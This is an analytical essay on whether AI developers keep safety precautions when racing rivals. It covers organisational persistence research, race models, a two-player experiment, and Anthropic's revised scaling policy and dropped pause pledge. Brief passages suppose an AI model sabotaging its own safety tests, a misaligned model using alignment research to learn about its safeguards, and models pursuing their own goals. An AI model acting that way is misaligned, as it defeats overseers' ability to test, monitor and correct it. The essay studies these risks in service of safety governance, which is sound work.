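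The researchers couldn't tell exactly when each firm had changed its model, so high turnover might have caused some of the changes. They doubt that this explains the pattern, partly because turnover was especially high at firms that had moved to autocracy, which a firm desperate to keep its staff would be unlikely to choose. The study also relied on founders' memories of their original ideas from several years earlier.

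Hannan and colleagues partly addressed the timing problem by following the firms until June 2001 and counting only failures that came after the interviews. Changing the model roughly tripled a firm's risk of failing. It had no clear effect on whether a firm went public, but among firms that did, it slowed the growth of market value by about 5% a month. Hiring an outside chief executive had no appreciable effect on failure once the researchers controlled for changes of model.

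In this second study, 60% of firms (94 of 156) kept their founder's model, but the higher figure comes from a coarser classification. In 48 of those 94 firms, neither the founder's nor the chief executive's answers fitted any of the five models, so the researchers counted the firms as unchanged even if the details differed. Of the 86 firms whose founders started with one of the five models, 46 (53%) kept it.

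Many of these firms changed despite the penalty for doing so, sometimes under pressure, which is a problem for the persistence view. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported from the project's interviews that investors sometimes pushed firms to control their employees more tightly, particularly when money was short. Hannan explained that firms often change how they manage people in order to cut costs. A cash shortage isn't the same as a race to build powerful AI, but it is a time when leaders feel they can no longer keep to their earlier principles.

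Firms that began as bureaucracies and remained so offer more support for the view. Among firms that kept their original model, no other type had significantly lower turnover. This surprised the researchers, because Silicon Valley engineers were supposed to hate bureaucracy. They suspect that the founders of these firms had planned for growth. One founder wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive, and set up systems that an interviewer thought would suit a far larger company. AI developers have grown very quickly, and if a company doubles its staff every year, its original employees make up at most an eighth of the total after three years. Unwritten habits known only to those employees will probably fade, so early written procedures may matter more for AI developers than they did for most of the firms in the study.

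The study didn't measure safety precautions, and it classified what leaders said they believed about employment, which may differ from what they did. The closest parallel is an AI developer that recruits people by telling them its mission is safety. The Stanford results suggest that many of its longest-serving employees would leave if it later gave up that mission. Losing them would seriously hurt a company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers, but its leaders might accept that if they thought they had to give up the mission to win the race.

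### The cost of building and the cost of running

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 40 units to build and 5 to run for each release, and is worth 15 per release because some customers won't buy a model without it. A developer that built the safeguard in a calm period will keep it, because 5 is less than 15. One that didn't will not build it now for a single release, because it would spend 45 to gain 15. Even if the two companies had equally careful leaders and faced the same pressure, they would behave differently because only one had already built the safeguard.

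A crisis can change these numbers in several ways.

| What the crisis changes | Developer that has the safeguard | Developer that would have to build it for one release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps it (5 is less than 15) | Does without (45 is more than 15) |
| The building cost doubles to 80 | Keeps it (5 is less than 15) | Does without (85 is more than 15) |
| The running cost rises to 20 | Drops it (20 is more than 15) | Does without (60 is more than 15) |
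| The safeguard becomes worth 50 | Keeps it (5 is less than 50) | Builds it (45 is less than 50) |

Early building makes a difference in the first two cases but not in the last two. Both developers go without the safeguard if pressure makes it burdensome enough to run, and both have it if evident danger makes it valuable enough. Whether an early safeguard persists therefore depends on whether the crisis makes safeguards harder to build or harder to run.

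How much a developer's history matters also depends on how far ahead its leaders look. A developer that expects ten more releases can spread the building cost over all ten, at 4 units each, so it would build the safeguard even now if running it cost less than 11 units. Its history would then matter only if the running cost were between 11 and 15. What developers already have affects their conduct most when their leaders can think only about the next release, and competitive pressure probably makes leaders think that way.

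Precautions differ greatly in how much of their cost comes from setting them up and how much from keeping them running. A secure computing cluster takes a long time to build, but much of the expense is over once it exists. Monitoring is more vulnerable to competition because it needs extra computing for as long as it runs, and computing is the resource that becomes scarcest in a race. Competition also makes it harder to justify keeping researchers on safety when they could be making the next model more capable. A pause takes little to set up, but the developer gives up progress for as long as it lasts, so the persistence view offers little reason to expect a developer to keep a promise to pause.

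Path dependence can preserve a safeguard that a developer would otherwise drop. Suppose the safeguard becomes worth 1 unit more with each release because other teams build their own work around it. After six releases it is worth 21 units, so the developer keeps it even if its running cost jumps to 20. If the same jump had come three releases earlier, when the safeguard was worth 18, the developer would have dropped it. In this case, the safeguard survives because it has had time to become useful to people who may not care about safety.

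### What Anthropic's policy built

Holden Karnofsky has described something like this happening at Anthropic. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks the earlier version gave the company better defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3. For models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability.

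Anthropic's researchers worked on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy created pressure to do so. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure that partners selling access to Anthropic's models ran the same filters. These people worked in different departments under different managers, and many had other work. The Responsible Scaling Officer met them regularly to coordinate the work. Karnofsky believes that without a common goal, only some departments would have made the defences a priority, and protection would have been weak.

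This is an example of what Sydow and colleagues call a coordination effect. One uncooperative department could have left a gap in the defences, so each department's effort was worth more when the others cooperated.

The company also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky says this affected later decisions about exemptions and changes to the classifiers. Staff often pointed out that if they changed something, "we'll have to explain why" in the next update. They could still weaken the defences for a good reason, but having to write the reason down discouraged changes that added risk.

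Karnofsky attributes most of the policy's effect to everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed a goal, and less to the threat of having to stop training. If he is right, the previous section's argument about enforcement is incomplete. A commitment that no outsider could enforce still changed what people did, because missing a public target would embarrass the company and annoy their bosses.

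The effect depended on the target being achievable. The next level of protection, ASL-4, seemed to require defences against government-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time without drastically slowing AI development. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make small improvements and hope they wouldn't need the full standard soon.

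He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the level at which the policy would require a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but GovAI lists the same perverse incentive among the company's justifications for changing the policy. Tests can continue on schedule through a crisis while the people who interpret the results come under growing pressure to find nothing wrong. An outsider who saw only that the tests continued could miss this.

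Karnofsky thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to hire and build more for security. But the policy also concentrated effort on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and especially on limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected the many small, "unsexy" improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic could probably have met their version without the new limits.

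Karnofsky is an insider who helped invent these policies and advised Anthropic on carrying out its own. He gave this account while defending a new version of that policy that dropped the implied promise to pause, so he had a stake in arguing that the useful part of the old policy didn't depend on that promise. Nobody outside the company can check what would have happened to its jailbreak defences without the policy. But he admits that he is unsure whether the defences were worth all the effort, which doesn't help his case. Even Mowshowitz, who criticised Anthropic for breaking its earlier promises, expects the new policy and its required reports to have some influence on what the company does.

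The rewriting gives some idea of how strong the inertia was. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, and Anthropic published the new version a year later, after what he calls a "very long and effortful process". So the old policy was hard to change, but a determined person with the leaders' support could change it in a year. That delay might matter if the period in which AI can do alignment research but can't yet take power is short. But leaders in a real crisis might need only a week. Meanwhile, Anthropic continued to add procedures. In April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

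### Wrong precautions and dissolved teams

Persistence helps only if the precautions that persist are good ones. Sydow and colleagues include the risk of inefficiency in their definition of path dependence, because an organisation that can't abandon a practice will eventually face circumstances the practice doesn't suit. Polaroid, for instance, had great difficulty changing its research priorities when it needed to develop a different kind of product. A developer that built its security to stop outsiders from stealing a model could be similarly slow to respond when its own AI agents become the threat. People can also keep a routine while gradually accepting worse results from it, as NASA did before it lost two space shuttles.

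Inertia also preserves a developer's commercial habits. Sales teams plan around a release schedule, investors expect revenue to keep growing, and the company signs contracts for data centres years ahead. These commitments can reinforce themselves just as safety tests can, and they usually involve more people and money. The persistence view therefore predicts that a developer will keep testing its models and keep releasing them quickly. If the two habits conflict, we can't tell which will give way just from knowing that both are old.

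The simplest objection is that leaders can close a team. A chief executive can order employees to abandon a practice, whereas nobody has that authority over the world's typists, whose continued use of the QWERTY keyboard is a standard example of lock-in. Sydow and colleagues accept this, so they describe lock-in within organisations as a narrow corridor that leaves some room for choice. They add that managers often find established practices extremely hard to change despite their formal authority. The difficulty presumably depends on what they are trying to remove. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, set up to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, within a year of announcing it. A separate team with its own name and budget is fairly easy to remove, but it would take much longer to remove a set of filters that engineers, customer support staff and outside partners have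 all built their work around.

A crisis may also weaken the lock-in. In a doctoral thesis, Obschonka simulated organisations whose members learn from one another and gradually settle into a fixed pattern. They escaped the pattern more easily when their members still differed from each other and a shock arrived from outside. Without outside pressure they didn't escape at all. Real companies are more complicated than this model, but the result is a reason not to read too much into a long quiet record. If a developer has run the same tests through five easy releases, we know only that it runs them when nobody has a strong reason to skip them. We would learn more if the tests had once delayed an important release by a month and the developer had still run them in full on the next model.

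## The view that the situation in the crisis decides

People who hold this view predict whether a developer will slow down by asking whether it is ahead or behind, what its rivals are doing, and how obvious the danger has become. They pay little attention to its record. If they are right, companies with careful and careless records will behave alike in the same position, and either will behave differently when its position changes.

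People who hold this view disagree about how developers will act in a crisis. Some expect them to be reckless, because each developer fears that a rival will build powerful AI first. Others expect them to be careful, because the people who run AI companies would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else.

### How a race could make careful developers reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success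 at 1 minus its "enmity", a number for how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.3 (a 60% chance of a success it values at 0.5). So the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4. At that level the second team gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or not, so it has no reason to try.

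If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, even though nobody on the team cares less about safety than before. The formula does not include anything the leader did or promised before the race.

The number of teams and what they know about each other also matter. The table shows the chance of disaster in the model when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everybody knows every team's capability |
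|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Information about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. AI developers can see much of each other's progress, since they sell their models and outsiders run the same tests on all of them.

A developer's past could still be informative in this model, because enmity toward a rival may last. Amodei's belief that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first is an example. An outsider who knows which rivals a developer is most averse to losing to could predict when it will cut corners, but this means looking in its record for signs of enmity rather than evidence of good safety practices.

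In the model, a disaster is also no worse for the team that causes it than for the others. That assumption is reasonable for extinction, and it weakens the deterrent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, the firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out will still suffer if another firm causes a catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

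In the same model, if one firm could convincingly bind itself early on to go slower, its rivals should slow down too, because they would have less to fear from it. Developers partly create the situation they later face, so even if that situation decides their conduct, their earlier choices might still matter by changing what rivals do.

### How danger could make reckless developers careful

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the opposite forecast in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. One of his reasons was that developers are likely to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which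 benefit a country by letting it threaten its enemy with destruction, because a developer can't threaten a rival with a catastrophe that would also kill its own staff. Even if the United States and China both thought the first to reach AGI would win everything, he expected fear of extinction to make them significantly less reckless.

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar argument. In TIME, she compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice under the whole crowd, including themselves. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". On this account, recognizing the danger to itself is enough for a developer to slow down, even if it has no concern for others.

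People often pay to avoid a danger they can see. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent heavily to stop computers from failing when the year changed to 2000. But no company could have overtaken its competitors by leaving its computers unrepaired. To predict how careful developers will be in an AI race, we need to know whether their fear of a disaster outweighs their fear of losing.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post, offers a way to compare the two fears. Suppose winning with a safe AI is worth 1 to a developer, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −1, and a disaster is worth −9. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

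| Chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster | If the rival pauses | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Building is worth 0.5 and pausing 0 | Building is worth −0.45 and pausing −1.4 |
| 20% | Building is worth −1 and pausing 0 | Building is worth −1.8 and pausing −2.6 |

At a 5% chance of disaster, the developer does better by building no matter what its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it does better by copying its rival, so the race is a stag hunt. The change comes at 10%, or at 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

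So in this example, obvious danger makes a developer willing to pause only if it is confident that its rival will pause too. Two frightened developers could still race each other to disaster, each building because it expects the other to. In that case, an outsider trying to predict a developer's conduct should find out whether the developer can check what its rivals are doing.

The result also depends on how much the people who decide value winning. One reader of the post observed that a leader who expects powerful AI to cure ageing may see winning quickly as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. If winning is as good as a disaster is bad, the chance of disaster has to reach 50% before mutual restraint becomes stable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a related argument from 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought that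 governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that being months behind could mean staying behind permanently. A demonstration of an AI's power could therefore raise both a developer's estimate of the chance of disaster and the value it places on winning, leaving its choice unchanged.

Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the standard theory of investment predicts delay when the outcome is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China have accelerated their spending on AI while acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. This is some evidence for the reckless version of this view. But it mostly concerns a danger that people have argued about rather than seen, and Shah's forecast was about what developers would do as they learned from failures.

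Shah's optimism depended heavily on AI improving gradually. He expected systems to fail first in ways that didn't cause extinction, and researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of hiding it and releasing the system again. If AI went from below human level to far smarter than any human within a week, he thought the chance of doom might be 70% or more. Developers can respond carefully only if a warning comes before the catastrophe and people recognise it.

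Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he told Wiblin that he opposes firm advance commitments because the best precaution keeps changing. Two or three years earlier, people had favoured adding more alignment research to models' training text so that the models could help with that research. Many now prefer to filter it out, partly because a misaligned model could use it to learn about its safeguards. A company that had committed to adding it would now have to keep doing so.

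He also described an obstacle to improvising in a crisis. Google DeepMind's Gemini models have to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes a model safer can unexpectedly make something else worse. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, though it can alter the filters around a model more quickly than the model itself. Even if fear suddenly makes a developer's leaders much more careful, what they can do right away depends on the tools they already have, as the persistence view predicts.

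### An experiment with a race between two players

The models above assume what each side wants and how well it reasons. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead observed people competing for money. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

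Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in every round. If both players chose Unsafe, they got 2 points each, and if both chose Safe, they got 1 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, only a player who had won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

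If both members of a pair always chose Safe, they could expect 59 points each. If they always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet after the first round, players on average chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured by asking each player to choose one of six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't playing as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often than the others, but the difference was not significant after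 adjustment for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. Because this search was exploratory, the patterns it found are more likely to be flukes than patterns correctly predicted in advance. The strongest predictor was the rival's last choice. In the fullest analysis, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose either, this would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

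The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and disappeared when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

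Players who started with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later, with odds about 1.2 times as high in the fullest analysis, but this result was only marginally significant. On a measure of fit where 0.2 to 0.4 would be excellent, the players' group and personal characteristics alone scored 0.006. Adding both players' last choices and the distance between them in the race raised the score to 0.035, and adding first-round choices raised it only to 0.037. Recent events predicted choices better than the opening move did, but none of these factors predicted them well.

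The researchers' preregistered analysis gave different results. The strongest predictor was the player's own last choice, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. The rival's last choice was only marginally significant. This analysis allowed for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, so part of the apparent reaction to rivals in the main analysis may be a lasting difference between pairs.

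The experiment offers decent evidence that rivals affect conduct, weak evidence that position does, and little evidence that danger makes players more careful. Raising the stated maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, even though players could see their own risk in every round.

The first-round choices slightly support the persistence view. They may have mattered more than the estimates imply, because a player who opened with Unsafe could provoke the rival into choosing it and then choose Unsafe again in response. The analysis would attribute that response to the rival's behavior. But the players had no staff, tools or routines, so the experiment could show only whether early conduct revealed something lasting about them, not whether early investments make it harder to change course.

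The experiment provides the least evidence about cheap talk, since players had no way to make promises. But players tended to copy each other, and someone who copies could truthfully promise to play Safe as long as the other player does, much as Kaplan promised that Anthropic would match its competitors if they all behaved well. A promise to play Safe regardless would be harder to keep. In a simplified version of the game, Fernández Domingos and Han found that always playing Safe was never a stable strategy, because a rival could choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win at little risk.

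We can't infer much about companies from people playing for a few pounds in a session of about twenty minutes. A developer's staff can object to its decisions, regulators can intervene, and customers remember what it did last year. Players could also avoid all danger by coming second, because only those who won or tied could suffer a setback. A developer that comes second would still suffer from a catastrophe that the winner caused, so real developers might be keener to make the whole race safer or, if Dziuda is right, less willing to drop out of it.

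### What organisations do under threat

A crisis may also change how well a developer thinks. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations become more rigid when something threatens their vital interests. They take in less information, a few people near the top make more of the decisions, and everyone falls back on the responses they have practised most. The paper based this conclusion on a review of earlier research, including experiments on stress, rather than new data.

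Suppose a developer learns that a rival is about to release a much better model. The developer's chief executive might stop consulting the safety team, decide the next steps with two or three colleagues, and order the company to do what it does best, which at most AI developers is training and releasing models. Habit would do little to help the company keep a promise to halt. Staff would be more likely to keep running a safety test that they have run before every release, since that is also a habit. But the test results could stop mattering if the few people now making decisions no longer had time to read them.

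Practised responses are most useful when the crisis resembles the ones people practised for. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, accepts that habitual responses sometimes work but finds that they often do harm when a threat is large, unforeseen and new. For example, staff at an AI developer who have spent years blocking dangerous requests from users might respond to a model that is sabotaging its own safety tests by tightening the filters on users' requests. This would follow their usual procedure carefully but would not address the sabotage.

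Training can reduce this problem. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends methods from organisations that run hazardous operations with few accidents, and from crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and question their captain. A developer that wanted its procedures to work in an unfamiliar crisis would therefore need to rehearse more than a checklist. Its junior staff would have to practise reporting unexpected events to the chief executive, who would have to practise listening to them.

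It is still unclear how often threats have these effects. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and called for more work on which threats make organisations rigid and under what conditions. Another theory, prospect theory, holds that people who expect a loss become more willing to gamble. George and colleagues (2006) combined it with threat rigidity to predict how organisations respond to threats to their legitimacy. The two theories can predict different behaviour from a developer that has fallen behind. A developer that usually tests its models for three weeks will probably keep doing so if it becomes rigid, but may skip two of those weeks to release its model sooner if it gambles.

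### Calm forecasts and heated choices

Anyone who promises restraint also has to predict how they will feel when they have to keep the promise. The economist George Loewenstein studied why people are bad at this. The encyclopedia entry *Hot-cold empathy gap* explains that people underestimate how much states such as anger, pain and hunger will affect what they do. It describes a 2008 experiment by Sayette and colleagues in which smokers, some calm and some craving a cigarette, predicted how they would respond to a strong craving in a later session. The calm smokers tended to underestimate how much they would want a cigarette.

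A chief executive who promises to pause may have little idea how it will feel to watch a rival take the lead while their own company's computers stand idle. They sincerely expect to keep the promise because they have misjudged their future self, whereas in time inconsistency a planner could work out in advance that the plan will fail. People also make this mistake about others, so a calm regulator who reads the promise may overrate it for the same reason.

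People in an agitated state also overestimate how long their feelings will last. A vow of caution that leaders make during a scare may be as unreliable as one they make years beforehand, which is a reason to wait and see what outlasts the pauses of 2026. The same problem affects predictions about how other people will behave. Shah was calm when he predicted that developers, who would be under enormous pressure, would act carefully in the face of extinction.

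Findings about smokers may not apply to company boards. Cravings and pain are bodily states that can pass within hours, while a board may take weeks over a decision and hear from lawyers, engineers and investors who don't all feel the same way. The empathy gap probably matters most when one or two leaders have to decide quickly, as threat rigidity theory predicts will happen in a crisis.

Rehearsal is more useful than introspection here, because a company can practise an action without knowing how its leaders will feel when they need it. A developer could stop a large training run for a day without warning its staff. The staff would get some practice at halting, and the leaders would find out what a short halt costs. But the leaders would know that work would resume the next morning. The drill would therefore show that the company is able to stop, but would reveal much less about whether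 its leaders would choose to stop while a rival was overtaking them.

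## Which promises and teams lasted once they became costly

AI developers have had to decide whether to keep several promises that proved harder to keep than they expected. Four cases between 2023 and 2026 had different outcomes. Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause, and OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, to which it had pledged a large amount of computing power. OpenAI also allowed itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival was careless, but it apparently has not done so. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, and the US government retaliated.

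### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to protect them. It expected its most immediate commitments, those for ASL-3, to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, and it used almost the same sentence in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote for the British government.

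Later versions made the pledge more detailed. In October 2024, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. By May 2025, Anthropic had said what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 protection before the protection was ready. It would start with temporary measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Anthropic planned to warn its staff that such pauses could happen, though it thought it would rarely need to take the most drastic steps.

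The people who designed these policies worried from the start about what a careful company should do if its rivals were careless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's original proposal, which let a developer continue if rivals' models were unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

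According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that this escape clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although it appeared only in a footnote.

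Anthropic also dropped some smaller promises before 2026. In 2023 it had committed to defining the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. It abandoned this commitment in March 2025, explaining in its changelog that dangerous capabilities don't naturally arrive in neat levels. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to prevent employees from stealing model weights if they had access to the systems that process them. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared the same day.

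By early 2026 the company was close to another threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. By then Anthropic had voluntarily done some of the required work by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

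### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". As GovAI explains, the company used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

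Part of the pledge to pause remains in an appendix. Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If a rival adopts just one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a model.

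A delay would hurt Anthropic least in these situations, because its rivals are either far behind or under similar restraints. If several developers are close together and one is careless, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait. An economist who considered the original pledge time-inconsistent would have predicted that roughly this part would survive.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times without restoring the general duty to pause. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4, from July, it said it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Neither Anthropic nor Amodei specified in these statements what evidence would lead to a pause or how long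 it would last.

Version 3.4 also redefines the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one, so if computing and better algorithms normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, they would have to make it about 81 times as effective. If AI only keeps progress from slowing down, the threshold doesn't apply, even if researchers would have achieved far less without AI. Anthropic chose this definition to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but a company could rely heavily on AI researchers for some time without crossing the threshold.

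### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky's first reason for withdrawing the pledge was that other companies would not stop if one company paused. He thought some firms not far behind the leaders would regard a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Kaplan made the same argument to TIME, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

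Karnofsky also didn't expect a lone pause to alarm governments into acting. Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused on such ambiguous evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

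Karnofsky's second reason was the pressure he had felt to find that models fell below the higher thresholds. He argued that Anthropic could describe its risks more honestly if crossing a threshold didn't automatically require a pause. GovAI partly agrees, but expects that if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk and justified releasing the model anyway, it would face much less reaction than it would have for openly breaking the pledge. Karnofsky's argument also supports the critics, because if the pledge made Anthropic reluctant to find danger, outsiders couldn't have relied on the pledge to produce a pause even if its wording had never changed.

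Finally, the next level seemed to require security against government-backed hackers, which was not achievable at the time. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky thought a pause to meet the standard might last for years. The research institute RAND describes the strongest version of such security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

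So a pledge that might have meant a short delay in 2023 seemed to require a very long one by 2026. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, doesn't believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If a company made the commitment only to look good, he expects it to abandon the commitment when keeping it would clearly start to hurt the company. He largely agrees with the people who call promises to pause cheap talk, and disagrees with them mainly about how much is lost when a company gives up such promises.

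### A broken promise or a permitted revision

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company described its first policy as a framework that would "evolve over time" and included a formal process for changing it. The company announced the new version and gave its reasons. It made the change before the old rule had required it to pause, so it never trained or released a model in violation of that rule.

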